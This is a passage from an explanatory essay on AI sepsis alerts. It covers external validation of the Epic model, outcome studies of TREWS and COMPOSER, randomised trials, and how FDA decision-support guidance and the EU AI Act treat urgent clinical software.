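The comparison with drugs is imperfect. An aspirin tablet contains the same substance everywhere, but a model's inputs depend on how each hospital orders tests and writes notes, so a model that performs well at one hospital may not do so at another.

Drug trials measure what happens to patients who take the drug, while most validations of models check only whether the predictions came true. The pneumonia network that probably rated asthma as protective would have passed that check, because the patients with asthma in its records did die less often. A trial in which the network decided whom to admit could have exposed the fault, but only by harming patients with asthma, whereas the readable model exposed it without putting anyone at risk.

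A doctor also wants to know whether the alert on the screen is wrong. Knowing that one alert in four is right does not help the doctor tell which one. Supporters of validation can reply that attributions do not help with this either, and that other checks on single cases need no explanation. One such check is the "indeterminate" label in COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model. Boussina and colleagues credit the label with cutting false alarms by 75% in earlier tests. But it would probably miss a mislabelled blood sample with a believable lactate of 3.1. The doctor might catch that error if the alert showed the result and its time, which requires no attribution.

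The last objection is that patients are owed reasons. A patient can fairly ask why she is getting antibiotics, but the answer usually comes from what the doctor found after the alert. "The computer flagged you, and then we found an infected wound" is a good reason for treatment. The objection is stronger when a score alone determines the outcome, such as who gets the last intensive-care bed. Nobody can explain that decision to the patient who doesn't get the bed without knowing the reasons for the score.

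### The Epic model before and after validation

The first Epic sepsis model was already widely used when external validation found that it performed poorly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 7% involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. At the alert threshold, its sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%, so in every 1,000 stays it would catch 23 of the 70 sepsis cases, miss 47 and send alerts for 158 stays without sepsis.

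A list of reasons beside each alert could not have revealed those figures. But hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when the study appeared, so they had not relied on tested performance in place of reasons.

The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Results also varied by hospital. Tuttle and colleagues cite outside tests of the first model with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

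Epic trained the second version on a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and hospitals can tune it to their own records. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version.

These figures exclude patients who developed sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the second version gives no reliable score that early without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total.

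The alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt staff to do both. The researchers think the effect was small, because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched models. They did not study whether patients fared better.

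### Deaths after TREWS and COMPOSER alerts

Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied patients' outcomes at five hospitals using TREWS, the Johns Hopkins alert. Among patients with sepsis, they compared those whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours with those whose alert was not. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alert. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the difference in death rates was 3.3 percentage points.

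Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the result concerns the benefit of responding quickly, not of installing TREWS. It may not show that responding quickly helps, because doctors probably confirm an alert sooner when the sepsis is obvious and later when a patient has several illnesses at once. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that appear in the record.

Boussina and colleagues compared patients with sepsis at two emergency departments before and after COMPOSER began alerting nurses in December 2022. The study included 5,065 patients from the 23 months before and 1,152 from the five months after.

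| Outcome | Before | Expected without alerts | Actual with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

The expected figures come from a statistical forecast based on the earlier period. Measured against that forecast, the alerts reduced deaths by 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 patients. The raw death rate fell by only 0.8 points. The rest of the reduction depends on the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible because the alerts ran through a winter, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse, but relying on a forecast makes the result less secure than a comparison with patients treated at the same time.

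Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The improvement in care and the nurses' response both make a real benefit more believable. Nurses received fewer than two alerts each per month, left only 5.9% unanswered, and most often chose "Will Notify MD Immediately". Patients whose nurses chose this answer got antibiotics sooner. The researchers did not look for harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. This gap is serious because only about one COMPOSER alert in five was right in earlier tests.

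The San Diego team also took practical steps to guard against its model deteriorating. It first ran COMPOSER silently while physicians reviewed the output. After launch, it checked the model's sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks, and it had set the levels at which it would retrain the model.

### What randomised trials add

Randomised trials of machine-learning sepsis alerts are few and small. Boussina and colleagues cite one with 142 patients, in which an alert reduced deaths and shortened hospital stays. In another, at a single centre, patients spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff used the Epic score. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on COMPOSER, says that few medical AI models reach randomised trials and even fewer show a meaningful benefit in them.

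A much larger trial tested a rule that anyone can read. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2024), Arabi and colleagues switched on an alert in random order across 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert was based on fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered consciousness. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. The trial gives hospitals randomised evidence that a readable alert can benefit patients, but it did not compare the rule with a complex model, which might have done better still.

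None of these studies can show whether reasons helped. Every COMPOSER alert listed the model's top reasons, and TREWS put stars beside its most important measurements, so neither study had a group that received alerts without reasons or stars. Some TREWS users came to trust the system without knowing its logic, which suggests that detailed reasons may not be essential, but these users also saw the stars.

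A hospital could test the effect of giving reasons by including them in a random half of its alerts. Deaths would be difficult to use as the outcome because the trial would need so many patients. If reasons lowered the death rate among patients with sepsis from 10% to 9%, a trial would need about 13,500 such patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two San Diego departments would take more than nine years to treat that many. A smaller trial could measure how soon patients with sepsis get antibiotics and how often patients without it get them needlessly.

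### How the FDA treats urgent software

American law makes a doctor's ability to check software part of the test for whether it is a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets them:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors.
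2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without issuing a specific diagnosis or directive.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

The guidance, which is not binding, recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the inputs and describing in plain language how they built and tested the model. The output should also give relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. The information most relevant to the decision should come first, with more detail available.

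The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency adds that people rely too heavily on automated suggestions when they have to act urgently. The table shows how the agency classifies some of its examples.

| Software | FDA's position | Main reason |
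|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient fits the guidelines | Not a device | The doctor has the time and information to check |
| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram without showing the key variables | Device | The doctor cannot review the basis |
| Predicts future heart and circulation problems from a few ordinary measurements | Device rules not enforced | Only one output is appropriate, and it is not urgent |
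| Predicts the same problems within 24 hours | Device | The decision is time-critical |
| Detects sepsis and sends an alert | Device | It gives a specific diagnostic output for a time-critical decision |

A good explanation can therefore keep a mammogram tool out of device regulation, but not a sepsis alert. The surgical patient's alert would still be a device even with the 80-word text that gives values, times and a suggested repeat test. It would also still be a device if a three-item points score replaced the model and software calculated the score and sent the alert, because the agency's sepsis example makes no exception for simple calculations.

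The FDA's reasoning fits some alerts better than others. The surgical patient's doctor can read the text in 20 seconds and repeat the lactate test in five minutes. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the second Epic model's correct alerts came a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before patients met the criteria for sepsis. A doctor could also study the model's design and testing once, before receiving any alerts, and then have only the patient's own data to check at the bedside.

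But few ward doctors will do that work, and a busy one may not have even five minutes to spare. The finding that clinicians under time pressure relied more on AI also supports the FDA's concern.

The law firm Covington points out that the agency has not said how soon a decision must be made to count as time-critical. A sepsis alert clearly qualifies, but a list of patients to see first on tomorrow's round might not.

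In the 2022 version of the guidance, time pressure counted against software under the third criterion. Critics objected that the law did not mention it. The FDA defended its position in rejecting a petition in January 2025, then revised the guidance a year later, according to the National Law Review. Faruq and Deoras (2026) of the FDA explain in a presentation on the new version, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that time pressure now counts under the fourth criterion. Urgent alerts remain devices, but the stated reason is now that doctors cannot check them in time.

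### What device status has meant in practice

Hospitals may still use an alert that counts as a device, but its developer normally needs the FDA's permission to sell it. For urgent alerts, American rules therefore come close to London's position, because evidence about the product replaces a reason the doctor can review. That evidence need not show that patients live longer. Under the common route, 510(k) clearance, the developer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

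In May 2026 Bayesian Health (2026), the company that sells TREWS, announced the first such clearance for a continuous AI sepsis monitor. Other authorised sepsis tools require a doctor to suspect sepsis first, according to Healthcare Dive. The company also said that continuous monitors had historically been outside FDA oversight. In practice this was true, even though the 2022 guidance already treated time-critical software as a device. Hospitals kept using uncleared sepsis alerts, and no enforcement action against a hospital became public in the first years after that guidance.

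Financial incentives may now change hospitals' choices more than enforcement has. In September 2026, Bayesian Health announced that Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, had approved an add-on payment for the cleared monitor.

A separate US rule covers predictive models inside certified record systems, whether or not the FDA regulates them. Mindbowser's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Regulations* (2026) dates the rule, known as HTI-1, to February 2024. It requires developers of certified systems to give users 31 kinds of information about each predictive model they supply, including its purpose, inputs, training data and test results. This information would help a hospital decide whether to switch a model on, but it does not include a reason for each alert. In December 2025 the responsible federal office proposed dropping these "model card" requirements, so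 hospitals should check whether they still apply.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body, or a safety component of one. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, expects many clinical systems to fall into this class. Developers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for a hospital to interpret the output, and supply instructions stating their accuracy and known limits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand those limits, guard against over-reliance and override the output. Hospitals must assign this oversight to trained staff who have the authority to carry it out.

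These duties do not require a list of factors beside every alert. A hospital could probably meet them with a risk score alone, as long as staff knew how to interpret it and when to distrust it.

The duties also do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's own list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. For a sepsis alert that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, the duties therefore start in August 2028.

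The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that seriously affect them. They can ask the organisation that used the AI what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. Ankolekar considers this a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations, although the Act does not define what makes an explanation meaningful. The right covers only systems on the list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general. A patient whom triage software sent to the back of the queue could use the right, but the surgical patient on her ward probably could not.

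European data protection law offers the patient little more. Its safeguards, which include meaningful information about the logic of a decision, apply to decisions "based solely on automated processing". Ankolekar points out the paradox that having a doctor make the final decision protects the patient but may also weaken her legal claim to an explanation. The doctor may know no more than she does about why the model produced its output.
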